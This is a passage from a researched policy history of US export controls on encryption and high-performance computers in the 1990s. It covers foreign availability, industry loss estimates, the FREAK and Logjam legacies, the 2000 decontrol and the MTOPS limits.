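Some of the new foreign suppliers had American companies behind them. One of those companies, TIS, had written a secure email program that used DES, and the British Ministry of Defence was interested in buying it. TIS could not export the program, even to a close ally. It got approval to export a 40-bit version, but found no customer for it at home or abroad.

TIS's British office then hired British scientists to write a new version from the same published specifications, using algorithms already available in Britain. Walker told Congress that TIS could apparently import the British program and sell it in the United States, and he thought the rules had achieved nothing except moving American jobs abroad.

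C2Net, a Silicon Valley company, had a similar arrangement with UK Web in London, and the two advertised "full-strength" encryption developed entirely outside the United States. RSA Data Security made a similar deal when it agreed to help fund Chinese government scientists. Hoffman and colleagues also reported that companies including RSA and Sun had bought foreign expertise and deliberately kept it abroad, where export rules were looser. The National Research Council noted that a foreign company could also buy an American one that already owned encryption products, and that the government generally made no attempt to get the products back.

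On 31 March 1998 Netscape published its browser's source code without any such agreement. It had removed the encryption, so the export controls did not apply. Nine programmers in Australia and three in Britain formed a group to put strong encryption back in. According to Wolfe, the first version, for Linux, was ready 15 hours after Netscape's release, and anyone could soon download a browser with 128-bit encryption. The group could produce an integrated product this quickly because Netscape had already written almost all of it.

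The committee advising the Commerce Secretary thought that partnerships with foreign encryption suppliers were legally very risky for American companies, though not unlawful in themselves. It expected more companies to take the risk. It also believed that these partnerships had helped to build up encryption skills in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel. An American company could keep some of its revenue through a partnership, so not all of the foreign partner's sales should be counted as American losses. But the programming was now done abroad, out of reach of American licensing.

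### Forecasts of lost sales

The industry's estimates of its losses varied enormously. The National Research Council collected several:

| Source of the estimate | What it measured | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Computer Security Association | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance | Revenue at risk in 1993 | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Encryption revenue exposed in 2000 | $3–6 billion |
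| Computer Systems Policy Project | Revenue from associated computer systems exposed in 2000 | $30–60 billion |

Calling revenue "at risk" or "exposed" means that a company might lose it, not that the company is predicted to lose all of it. A figure of $60 billion is easy to repeat in a political argument without that qualification.

Estimates of the market at stake differ mostly because they count different things. Walker told Congress about a computer company that had lost two European sales worth about $80 million because it could not export the encryption in a larger system. The encryption was presumably worth a small fraction of that, but the company lost the full value of both sales. Counting the full value of every computer system that might need encryption makes the market at stake huge.

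It is also hard to know when a company has lost a sale because of the controls. A customer may reject an American bid for several reasons without explaining any of them. Or it may never ask for a bid, either because it knows about the export rules or because American products cost too much. The council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, but it thought the low end of the range, a few hundred million dollars a year, was significant and likely to grow.

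Nobody could properly test the forecasts for 2000, because the government dropped most of the controls that January. The limited earlier evidence suggests losses far below the largest estimates. Brokat's annual revenue in 1997 was about $6 million, a thousandth of the low end of the Business Software Alliance's estimate. The Commerce and NSA study also found that American companies were holding their market share in most countries.

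But the industry's worry about future sales was reasonable. The council explained that organisations rarely replace software once their other systems depend on it, so a company that enters a market early can keep its lead for years. If the government had kept the controls while internet commerce grew, there might have been many more companies like Brokat, though nobody can tell how many.

### The count in 2016

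In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar tried to repeat the 1999 George Washington University study. By then the debate was about whether governments should require back doors in encryption. The researchers asked readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter to suggest products, received about 600 entries, and then searched Wikipedia, app stores and code repositories. They found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. Few had been on the 1999 list.

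| Date of survey | Foreign products | Foreign countries | American products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1993 | 264 | 21 | 288 |
| December 1997 | 656 | 29 | 963 |
| May 1999 | 805 | 35 | Not recounted |
| February 2016 | 546 | 54 | 304 |

These figures probably differ because the surveys used different methods on a market that had changed almost completely. The number of foreign products fell by about a third after the United States relaxed its controls, and the number of American products fell even faster. The foreign share of all products therefore rose from 41% in 1997 to 63% in 2016, although the industry had said that the controls were holding American companies back. Schneier and colleagues suggested that fewer products were needed once people anywhere could download the same one, and they called both their own total and the 1999 total lower bounds.

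They also wrote that the 1999 survey had shown that the controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world. A list of products cannot establish this, because it contains no information about what would have been available without the controls. It can show that people in many countries know how to write encryption software and offer it to others, which, for software, largely meets the first two conditions for a supply shift. The 1999 list even included products from Russia and Iran, so those countries did not need a willing foreign seller.

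A count of products does not show whether buyers switch, because it gives every product the same weight. The only Algerian entry in 2016, a free tool for programmers, counts as much as OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's websites used to protect their connections. Schneier and colleagues listed OpenSSL under Australia, although the people who worked on it lived in several countries. They thought that a criminal who wanted to avoid an American back door could easily find a foreign product. But they found that the most widely used products were still American, and they expected people who were not worried about surveillance to keep using them.

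## Encryption: what the controls delayed and why they were dropped

The case that the controls worked rests on American firms' dominance in widely used software, which a count of products does not measure. The National Research Council made this case in 1996, even though it wanted the government to loosen the rules. It judged that the controls had had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption around the world and had clearly cut foreign sales of American products with encryption. More than half of the world's sales of information technology came from the United States, so restricting American products affected much of what people were likely to buy. Very few foreign firms offered general software, such as a browser, with encryption built in.

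The industry itself complained that the controls had cut its sales. When a company lost a foreign sale because of the controls, the customer either bought encryption from another supplier or went without. Where nobody else sold a comparable integrated product, the controls also delayed the customer's use of encryption, as the government intended.

Supporters of the controls added that much of the traffic intercepted around the world was still unencrypted. The council did not think this proved much, because few people in the United States encrypted anything either, although they could legally use whatever encryption they liked. It thought that indifference to security and the controls probably both played a part. In August 2000, Diffie and Landau still called the share of the world's communications protected by encryption "minuscule". They blamed this partly on political opposition, but also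 on the difficulty of building encryption into a communication system, and the expense of doing so when most of the benefit comes only once nearly everyone has it.

The comparison with the United States is less informative because the export rules also weakened the encryption Americans could conveniently buy. Low use at home may therefore have been partly a result of the controls.

The controls also did not delay some of the people the government most wanted to listen to, because major powers made their own encryption. The council thought that large corporations and rich governments were generally better able to make their own than small companies and poor governments, which depended on what they could buy. The controls therefore probably worked best against buyers with modest resources.

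### Forty years out of fifty

Diffie and Landau make a larger claim than the council. They say the United States used export controls for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of encryption, and that the policy succeeded for forty of those years before failing in the 1990s.

Most of those forty years came before DES and public-key cryptography, so they are a poor test of whether a control can survive the spread of knowledge. By Diffie and Landau's reckoning, the policy still held for about 13 years after DES became a standard in 1977 and the knowledge was public. Civilian demand was also low for much of that time, because few businesses yet needed their computers to communicate securely with strangers' computers.

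For browsers, the delay was roughly four years. By February 1996 Americans could buy a boxed copy of Netscape Navigator with 128-bit encryption, but most foreign customers could not legally get the equivalent from Netscape until January 2000. Some got it sooner because the government exempted banks and a few other kinds of business, and from 1998 anyone who looked for it could download a version made by Australian and British programmers.

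The value of those four years to American intelligence is secret. However, 13 of the 16 members of the National Research Council's committee had security clearances, and the committee still concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It thought export controls could slow the spread of products but not contain the spread of knowledge, and that widespread civilian use was inevitable in the long run. It wanted the government to relax the controls in stages and use the time to adapt.

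### How an export rule weakened products at home

Because so much of their market was abroad, many companies sold Americans the export version too, rather than pay for a second one. Programming a second version was fairly cheap. The council found that most of the extra expense came later, from marketing, manufacturing, supporting and maintaining two products instead of one. If a program ran on 50 kinds of computer, the company would have 100 versions to maintain.

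American customers alone would have had to want strong encryption enough to cover that expense. They seldom did, because people buy a spreadsheet to work with numbers, and encryption is at most a welcome extra.

Encryption controls were harder to plan for than other differences between markets. The council considered the objection that exporters routinely adapt their products to different electrical standards, safety rules and languages. A manufacturer can look up another country's electrical standard, but a company that wanted to export encryption could not know in advance whether it would get a licence, and the government sometimes refused for classified reasons that it could not explain. Small companies, which had no export lawyers, were the most likely to leave encryption out.

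Netscape made two versions of Navigator, but most Americans ended up with the weaker one because downloading it was more convenient than getting the boxed version. Foreigners could also download it, so it had only the encryption that was easy to export. The boxed version could use 128-bit keys.

Microsoft took a different approach with Windows NT 4, which it had permission to ship worldwide with a replaceable encryption module. The supplied module used 40-bit keys. American customers could install a stronger one, but the council expected that many would not bother.

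The controls also harmed products that the government did not want to restrict. The program Kerberos used encryption mainly to check users' identities before letting them into a computer system. The rules exempted products that only checked identities, but Kerberos could also encrypt messages, so most sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code, including the part that the identity checks needed. One company told the council that it had removed every encryption feature from a product, even the exempt ones, because of what it believed the export process would involve.

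The FBI also saw these effects, and wrote to the council in December 1995 that the controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption products sold in the United States. This suited the FBI, because encryption made wiretaps less useful. The Congressional Research Service says that the Clinton administration deliberately used export controls to influence which encryption products Americans could get, partly because it doubted that a direct restriction on domestic use would succeed. Anyone judging the controls therefore has to decide whether weaker encryption at home counts against them, since it helped the police but made American businesses more vulnerable to theft.

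Weak encryption abroad also exposed American businesses. The council described a multinational company whose customer support office in China was broken into. The intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have reduced the damage, but the export rules had hindered this. The usual leniency towards American-controlled firms did not easily cover the site because a Chinese company owned it.

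### The weak modes in 2015

Some of the weakened encryption outlasted the controls by 15 years. When a browser connects to a secure website, it first agrees with the server on a type of encryption and then on a secret key for the session. The standards for these connections included "export-grade" options to comply with the American rules. Besides the 40-bit limit, the rules capped the public keys used for agreeing on the secret key at 512 bits. A 512-bit public key is much weaker than its length suggests, because an attacker can find the private key by factoring a large number, which is far faster than trying every possible key.

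Modern browsers did not ask for the export-grade options, but many servers still accepted them. In March 2015 researchers led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan at INRIA in Paris announced FREAK, an attack that relied on those servers. The attacker sits between the browser and the server and changes the browser's request into a request for export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should reject this key, but bugs made several browsers, including Internet Explorer and Safari, accept it. The attacker then breaks the key and can read or alter everything the browser and server send each other.

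Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) had been scanning the internet for servers that accepted the weak keys. On 3 March, the day of the announcement, the keys were accepted by 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates and 9.6% of secure web servers at the million most popular domain names. The first figure fell to 6.5% as operators disabled the keys. On 10 March the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were still listed as accepting them.

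The attack was cheap partly because servers reused their keys. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) explains that a server usually generated one export-grade key and kept using it until the next restart, which might not come for a long time. An attacker who broke that key once could then read the traffic of every vulnerable visitor whose connection he could intercept. Researchers broke the key for the NSA's public website for about $100, which let them insert content into the site but did not get them into the agency's network.

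A second attack that year, Logjam, exploited the method that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976 for agreeing on a secret key, which also had a 512-bit export version. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the paper on the attack, traces it to a flaw in the connection standard itself, in which the server's signature did not cover its choice of encryption, so an attacker could pass off the weak version as the normal one. The researchers found that 8.4% of 539,000 secure sites at popular domains accepted the weak version. Most of these sites used one of two 512-bit numbers. After about a week of preparatory computing for each number, the researchers could break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds (*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*).

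These percentages measure how many servers were open to attack, not how many were attacked. The old export rules were also not the only cause. By 2015 nothing in them required a server to accept weak keys, and operators had kept the option so that old software could still connect. But the option existed only because of the controls, and it endangered people in the country that had imposed them. The industry's forecasts of lost sales could not have captured this risk.

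### Getting other suppliers to agree

By the late 1990s the administration accepted one of its critics' main points, that unilateral controls were unlikely to work. In testimony printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002), Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, wrote that controls without a multilateral approach "have little chance of success". The government responded by seeking an agreement with the other suppliers.

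The United States appeared to get international backing for its encryption controls in December 1998 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which then had 33 members. Since 1991 the common rules had let governments release mass-market software without restriction, which, according to Reinsch, had freed encryption software by accident. The members now agreed to put mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits back on the common list. In return, they removed all encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits, along with consumer goods such as DVD players, whatever the key length.

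The agreement was meant to remove the willing seller, one of the four conditions for a supply shift. Foreign firms would still know how to make strong encryption and be able to produce it, but their own governments could stop them from exporting it.

The weakness was national discretion. Members shared a list, but each government decided for itself what to license. Some, such as Denmark, had not previously restricted encryption exports, and Diffie and Landau say the administration expected them to start. Reinsch was more careful in public. He told the Senate that the agreement did not forbid exports above 64 bits, which most members' policies permitted, and meant only that governments would review the products first. Foreign companies could therefore still compete if their governments approved the sale.

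### The reversal

Reinsch gave this testimony on 10 June 1999, at a hearing on a Senate bill called the PROTECT Act. The bill would have freed exports of strong encryption whenever a board of government and industry members found that foreign products of the same strength were generally available. This would have given encryption something like the foreign availability test that other goods already had. Reinsch opposed the bill, arguing that availability was one factor among several and that the bill would put it above national security and public safety. He also objected that the bill would free 64-bit products when Wassenaar had freed only 56-bit ones.

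At the same hearing, Senator John Kerry, a former prosecutor who sat on the Intelligence Committee, said he had hoped the controls would slow the spread of encryption and shape what foreigners bought, but no longer believed the United States could do this alone. He cited that morning's *New York Times* report on the count of 805 foreign products.

The House had its own bill, the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act, with 257 co-sponsors out of 435 members. By 23 July five committees had approved it. Diffie and Landau describe it as heading for a vote of the full House when the administration gave in. Its prospects look less certain in the Congressional Research Service's account, because each committee had approved a different version. Three versions relaxed the export controls, while those from the Armed Services and Intelligence committees increased the President's power to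 restrict exports. The House leadership would have had to choose between them. The co-sponsors' 257 votes were also 33 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto if every member voted.

On 16 September, three months after Reinsch had said that even 64 bits went too far, Vice President Al Gore announced that key length would no longer matter much for exports. Five days later, President Clinton sent Congress a proposal that included $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to help investigators get around the strong encryption that the government had failed to keep scarce.

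The new rules came out on 14 January 2000. After a single technical review, a company could sell a retail product with keys of any length to private customers in almost every country. If it heard nothing from the government within 30 days, it could start shipping. "Retail" meant roughly that the company sold the product widely and in large volume, and did not tailor it to each customer or design it to protect communications networks. Programmers could put free source code on the internet if they notified the government.

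A good deal stayed under control:

- Sales to the seven countries that the government accused of supporting terrorism remained off limits.
- Sales of non-retail products to foreign governments still needed a licence.
- Products for protecting large communications networks could not count as retail.
- Companies still had to submit products for review and report where they sent them.

Windows NT with strong encryption could therefore be exported freely, while a custom-designed telephone switch could not. Diffie and Landau call this a clever compromise, because national communications networks are the main target of American interception. The review also let the government keep seeing some of what companies were making. Because the administration had changed a regulation rather than a law, a later administration could reverse the change.

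In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners, including the United States, Japan and Switzerland. American companies still needed licences for some sales that their European rivals could now make freely. On 17 July the administration removed the licence requirement for the EU's 15 members and several other allies, including for sales to their governments. Companies still had to submit products for review, but could ship them to these countries without waiting for the result.

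According to Diffie and Landau's *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, the NSA approved both sets of changes in 2000, although everyone understood that more traffic would become unreadable. The policy also survived the attacks of September 2001. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea after several weeks.

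### Why the government gave way

The government had known since at least 1993 that foreigners could make strong encryption, and Clinton refused to treat that as decisive in his 1996 order. So the existence of foreign products alone cannot explain why the policy changed in 1999 rather than five years earlier.

The growth of the internet explains the timing better. Reinsch told the Senate that the number of computers connected to it had risen from 5.8 million in January 1995 to 43.2 million in January 1999. Weak encryption had mainly been a problem for the companies selling it, but as banks, shops and hospitals moved their business online, it became a problem for their customers too. Even the Justice Department's witness called encryption essential for preventing crime. The government had already been narrowing the general rule through exemptions, and by the end of 1998 it allowed strong encryption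 for banks, insurers, health care providers and online merchants in many countries.

Diffie and Landau also give weight to open-source software, which anyone may read and modify. A licensing system works best when one identifiable company controls a finished product. If an operating system left the United States as source code without encryption, foreign programmers could add encryption far more easily than they could to a program whose code was secret. This weakened the American advantage in integrated products, which had been the main reason the controls worked. But most people still used ordinary commercial software in 1999, so open-source software was more a threat to the policy's future than an explanation of what had already happened to it.

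The courts probably influenced the new rules' special treatment of source code, which was missing from an earlier draft. In May 1999 an appeals panel ruled for Bernstein, and the government had reason to fear that the Supreme Court might eventually do the same. The special treatment made it easier to ask the courts to drop the case. But privacy groups and the industry had also complained about the draft, so the litigation may not have been decisive. The panel had not ruled on the finished programs that companies sell, so its decision gave the government no legal reason to free Navigator or Windows from the controls.

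The effect of European distrust is harder to assess. In April 1999 a report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, a surveillance network that the United States, Britain and other English-speaking allies used to intercept commercial communications. Diffie and Landau say that many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying for commercial advantage, and that this ended their willingness to cooperate on encryption. The timing only partly fits this account. The European Commission had expressed strong reservations about regulating encryption in October 1997, and the EU's own decontrol came five months after the American rules. ECHELON may have helped defeat the Wassenaar plan, but European governments were already reluctant.

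The armed forces had their own reason to want the export rules changed. They hoped to save money by buying commercial software, but the rules discouraged companies from putting adequate encryption in it. Diffie and Landau argue that without a change, the government would have had to keep paying for custom-built products it could no longer afford. Their argument follows from the weakening of products at home, but they cite no official who gave this as a reason, and they worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in the outcome.

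They also suggest that the intelligence agencies had become less committed to defending the controls. The administration justified the controls in public by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, and its proposals came to suit police officers who wanted to read a particular suspect's messages under a court order. Such access was of little use to an agency that scanned foreign traffic in bulk and in secret.

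Electoral politics probably affected when and how the administration made the announcement. Gore was running for President and wanted Silicon Valley's support, and Congress might have passed a law that took the decision away from the administration. Acting first let Gore take the credit and the executive keep its powers. But the industry's influence and the support in Congress would both have been weaker if the internet had not made encryption matter to so many businesses.

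Foreign availability therefore explains only part of the reversal. It did not change the government's policy while demand was low, and in 1999 foreign firms had still not replaced the main American products. But it undermined the administration's preferred alternative, which was to allow strong encryption in return for access to the keys. If American companies had been the only possible source, customers who needed strong encryption for online business might have had to accept that bargain. Instead they could refuse it and look for foreign products, and the longer the controls lasted, the more reason foreign firms had to build them. The council had noted in 1996 that officials looked at what foreign firms were selling at the time, while American companies worried about what those firms would sell next.

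Foreign supply mattered much more in the change of July 2000. The main decision had been made six months earlier, and no election promise or court deadline required a further step. The EU had let its companies sell without a licence to other member states' governments and to close allies, and the United States followed within seven weeks.

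## High-performance computers in the 1990s

In the 1990s, while relaxing its controls on encryption, the US government also repeatedly loosened its limits on exports of fast computers. Officials argued, much as the software industry had, that buyers could get such machines anyway. But computers, unlike programs, have to be made in factories, and American companies supplied most of the fast ones at the time.

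### A limit measured in speed

Governments use fast computers to design weapons, simulate nuclear explosions and process signals from radar and sonar. Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled nearly all computer exports to communist countries. Then personal computers began selling in the millions, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted export controls on the first of them, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. The government now had to distinguish ordinary computers from supercomputers.

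In 1991 the United States agreed with Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers, on an export control threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials could work out a computer's rating from its hardware without running a program on it. The rating depended mainly on how fast the processors carried out instructions and on the length of the numbers they handled. It ignored the size of the memory and took little account of how quickly processors could exchange data, so two computers with the same rating could differ greatly in usefulness. (The later controls on AI chips also use a performance formula.) In 1994 the threshold rose to 1,500 MTOPS. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), Washington had wanted 2,000, but Japan objected.

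In January 1996 the Clinton administration replaced the single limit with four tiers of countries. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives the terms:

| Tier | Countries | When a sale needed a licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | Never |
| 2 | 106 countries, including South Korea, Poland and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
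| 3 | 50 countries, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and weapons programmes, above 7,000 for others |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Almost always, and the government would normally refuse |

In tier 3, the exporter had to decide whether a buyer was civilian. This was particularly hard in China, where many state-owned companies had close ties to the armed forces. In November 1997, Congress returned some of that decision to the government. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department of any planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and the government then had ten days to object. The President could raise this threshold only after reporting to Congress and waiting about six months.

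The licensing limits for tier 3 rose quickly after that. These are the main steps:

| Announced or in force | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

*Revisions to License Exception CTP* (Federal Register, 2000) ended the distinction between civilian and military buyers and justified the new limit by the "widespread commercial availability" of computers up to 28,000 MTOPS. The civilian limit had risen 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many office computers would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rules.

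### The study behind the 1996 limits

Goodman and colleagues had about three months in 1995 to find a defensible limit. They started from three premises the policy depended on: some important military work requires fast computers, some hostile countries have the skills to do that work, and governments can control the machines. To test these premises, they estimated two speeds.

The lower bound for the export-control threshold was the speed of the fastest computer that had become impractical to control. That judgment depended on whether the machine was small, whether its maker had sold thousands of them, whether dealers sold it, and whether customers could upgrade it themselves. Silicon Graphics, for example, made a computer that cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. The owner of a two-processor model could switch it off, insert more processor boards and restart it, and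 the company might never know.

They assumed that such a machine could no longer be controlled about two years after it went on sale, when a second-hand market had developed. By this estimate, the lower bound was 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

Military needs set the upper bound. The researchers asked engineers and scientists for the least powerful computer on which they could still do their work, which was often much slower than the one they had. Many weapons research and design tasks needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. But one group of research tasks needed about 7,000 or more, and a group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed about 10,000 or more.

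An export limit makes sense only if important military tasks need faster computers than the ones nobody can track. In mid-1995, a limit of 3,000 MTOPS would have burdened exporters without stopping a determined buyer, who could get a 4,000-MTOPS machine through a dealer or second-hand. A limit of 7,000 MTOPS could still keep the more demanding tasks out of reach. But once computers that nobody can track are fast enough for every important military task, no enforceable limit can keep any of those tasks out of reach.

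The administration adopted a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in tier 3. According to Goodman and colleagues' forecast, this limit would be out of date by 1997. They recommended reviewing the limits every year, but the government left this one in place until July 1999. The limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers was already too low to enforce by their standard when it took effect. It could still have prompted officials to examine sales more closely, a purpose they accepted for a low limit.

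In 1998, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* repeated the exercise and concluded that the controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". It had become difficult to find an extremely important task that a hostile country was likely to attempt and that depended on a computer the government could still control.

### What the auditors found

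GAO thought the administration had relied on poor evidence when it relaxed the controls. Goodman and colleagues said the cost of tracking the machines had become intolerable, but they never calculated it. They estimated that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand machines. The government had also asked them to assess how countries such as China could use fast computers for military purposes, but they covered only American uses. The principal author told GAO that the government did not collect the necessary data.

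Officials then set the new limits without assessing the threat themselves. They could not explain to GAO why they chose a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when their own study had found that exports could not be controlled below a level at least twice as high.

GAO showed that the study had not proved its case, but not that the study was wrong. It accepted that advances in computing were making control harder, and the ratings of desktop computers a few years later support the study's general forecast. But nobody had shown that a determined Chinese or Russian buyer could easily get a 7,000-MTOPS machine in 1996.

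High-performance computers also had military value. In June 1998 the Energy Department finished a study of what they could do for nuclear weapons programmes. The department expected China to benefit most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests, because simulations can partly replace tests. India and Pakistan could probably make better use of computers in the range of 1,000–4,000 MTOPS after their tests that May, which had given them data for simulations. A country building its first simple bomb needed only personal computers. Two and a half years before the study, the administration had let civilian buyers in all three countries buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence.

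GAO also looked for foreign suppliers, using the legal test of foreign availability, and found very few:

- Three Japanese companies competed with American ones worldwide. Two said they had sold nothing to tier 3 countries, and the third did not provide usable figures.
- A German company had made a few sales to tier 3 countries above 2,000 MTOPS.
- A British company could make such machines but had never sold one outside the European Union.
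- China, India and Russia built their own in small numbers, and these were slower and of lower quality than Western ones.

Japan, Germany and Britain also had controls similar to the American ones. GAO added in a companion report that American exporters could not name a single tier 3 sale they had lost to a foreign rival. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the rules had been relaxed two years before GAO asked. American companies had sent 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licences by September 1997, so Chinese buyers had little reason to look elsewhere. But a Commerce Department study from 1995, before the relaxation, had also found that American companies dominated the market.

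The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept. It looked instead at "worldwide" availability, which included American computers already abroad. Critics of encryption controls had pointed to foreign makers, whereas the department argued that American companies had sold too many computers to track. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said that the United States helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

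### American machines in weapons laboratories

In the best-known failure of the controls, an IBM subsidiary illegally supplied 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The United States had already refused several Russian requests for American computers for nuclear-related work. On 31 July 1998 the Justice Department announced that the subsidiary had pleaded guilty to 17 counts and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

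McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16 computers and identify the laboratory as Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb. Washington demanded the machines back. After two years of negotiations, Russia instead agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. The centre opened in October 1999. In a similar case in 1997, a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha without a licence, but that computer was returned to the United States.

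In neither case did supply shift to another country, since the computers were American. The Russian case is slight evidence against the critics, because a laboratory that could easily have bought equivalent machines from another country would have had less reason to get them illegally from IBM. But it also shows how little the government could see after a sale. Inspectors could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that it was easy to conceal how it was used. China did not allow such inspections until 1998.

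### Adding up small computers

A buyer could also try to get round the limit by linking many slower computers into a cluster. GAO lists a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II, an ordinary chip in 1998, at 408.33 MTOPS. A company could sell one to a military buyer in tier 3 without a licence. Five add up to about 2,042 MTOPS, just above the 1996 military limit, and 18 add up to 7,350, above the civilian limit.

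This total only adds up the computers' individual ratings, and there was no approved way to rate a cluster. Computers lose some of their combined speed when they work together. At the 75% efficiency one advisory committee assumed, a cluster needs 23 computers instead of 18 to pass 7,000 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues thought even 75% was too optimistic for most problems.

The main difficulty is moving data. The processors in a single large computer exchange data through fast built-in connections. The networks that linked ordinary workstations in 1995 were 10 to 100 times worse, both in how much they could carry and in how long each message took.

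Suppose a calculation takes one processor 100 hours, and 18 processors can share it equally, so that each has about 5.6 hours of work. In a large integrated computer, exchanging intermediate results adds one hour, for a total of 6.6. In a cluster whose network is ten times slower, the exchange takes ten hours and the total is 15.6. If the network is 100 times slower, the total is 105.6 hours, and the buyer would have done better with a single processor. All three 18-processor machines have the same theoretical speed.

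A cluster performs almost as well as a large computer when its processors rarely need to communicate. Searching for an encryption key, as Doligez did with about 120 workstations, is one such task. Clusters also did well at some seismic and image-processing work. They did badly at weather prediction because each part of the calculation constantly needs results from neighbouring parts. Goodman and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of the military research and development programmes they examined could manage on clusters or networks of computers that export controls could not effectively restrict. Many of the operational tasks could not, partly because a cluster was too large and used too much power for an aircraft.

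Better networks and software gradually reduced these losses. The Cox Committee, a House committee that investigated technology transfers to China, reported in 1999 that Chinese buyers were clustering less powerful computers. GAO had criticised the earlier relaxation, but its *Export Controls* (2000) called the system itself ineffective because it controlled individual machines and could not stop anyone from linking slower ones. IT World Canada reported that the Bush administration's arguments for the limit of 190,000 MTOPS included clustering and the expected arrival of servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors.

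### Spread knowledge, scarce suppliers

The knowledge needed to build fast computers had spread. Soviet engineers had been building computers with several processors since the early 1960s, and by the mid-1990s China had at least a dozen such projects. But the target countries did not meet the condition about production, because their manufacturers depended increasingly on American and other Western chips and usually got detailed information about new ones later than Western companies did.

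India came closest to what the critics predict. In 1986 its weather bureau got an American Cray supercomputer under conditions that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Frustrated by such conditions and by the price of foreign machines, Indian engineers built their own supercomputer, the Param, from chips sold on the open market. Goodman and colleagues report more than 30 installations in India and five other countries, including Russia. The controls therefore helped create a foreign supplier. But the Param used American processors, and American officials believed that it still ran at only about 2,000 MTOPS in 1998.

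Japan could produce excellent supercomputers in quantity, but its government also restricted their sale, so the control was not really unilateral at the top of the market. The condition that requires a free and willing seller was mostly not met. Other suppliers were not pushing Washington to relax the control, either. The Wassenaar members raised the limit on their common list to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2002, 11 months after the United States had announced that level for tier 3, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) brought the general American rule into line a year later.

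There is also little sign that buyers switched. American exports of high-performance computers rose from 301 in the 1995 fiscal year to 3,330 in 1997, and those to tier 3 countries rose from 25 to 171, although the minimum speed for a computer to be counted changed slightly.

American companies lost time and money to export licensing, but the government rarely refused a sale. In the 1995 fiscal year it approved 395 of 459 applications and denied one, and exporters withdrew the rest. Like the encryption figures, these leave out companies that never applied.

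The controls on mid-range computers weakened mainly because American companies kept making faster ones for ordinary customers. If Goodman and colleagues were right that such a machine could no longer be controlled two years after its release, a limit could keep a determined buyer about two years behind. The government could still hope to deny a buyer the largest supercomputers altogether, because they cost more than $10 million each, sold in the tens at most and needed the maker's staff to install and run them.

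## The Soviet gas pipeline and commercial satellites

Japan joined the United States in restricting supercomputers, but in two other disputes allied firms already had the technology and their governments refused to impose the same restrictions. In 1981 and 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from equipping a Soviet gas pipeline. From 1999 it applied weapons export controls to every commercial satellite, which no other country with a space industry did.

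### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies controlled exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). By 1989 it had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes CoCom as an informal "gentlemen's agreement", because some governments did not want to advertise that they were restricting Soviet trade. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of forbidden technologies, which applied to all members at once. A member could request an exception to sell a listed item if the item no longer mattered militarily or the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. In the 1970s, members requested thousands of exceptions a year.

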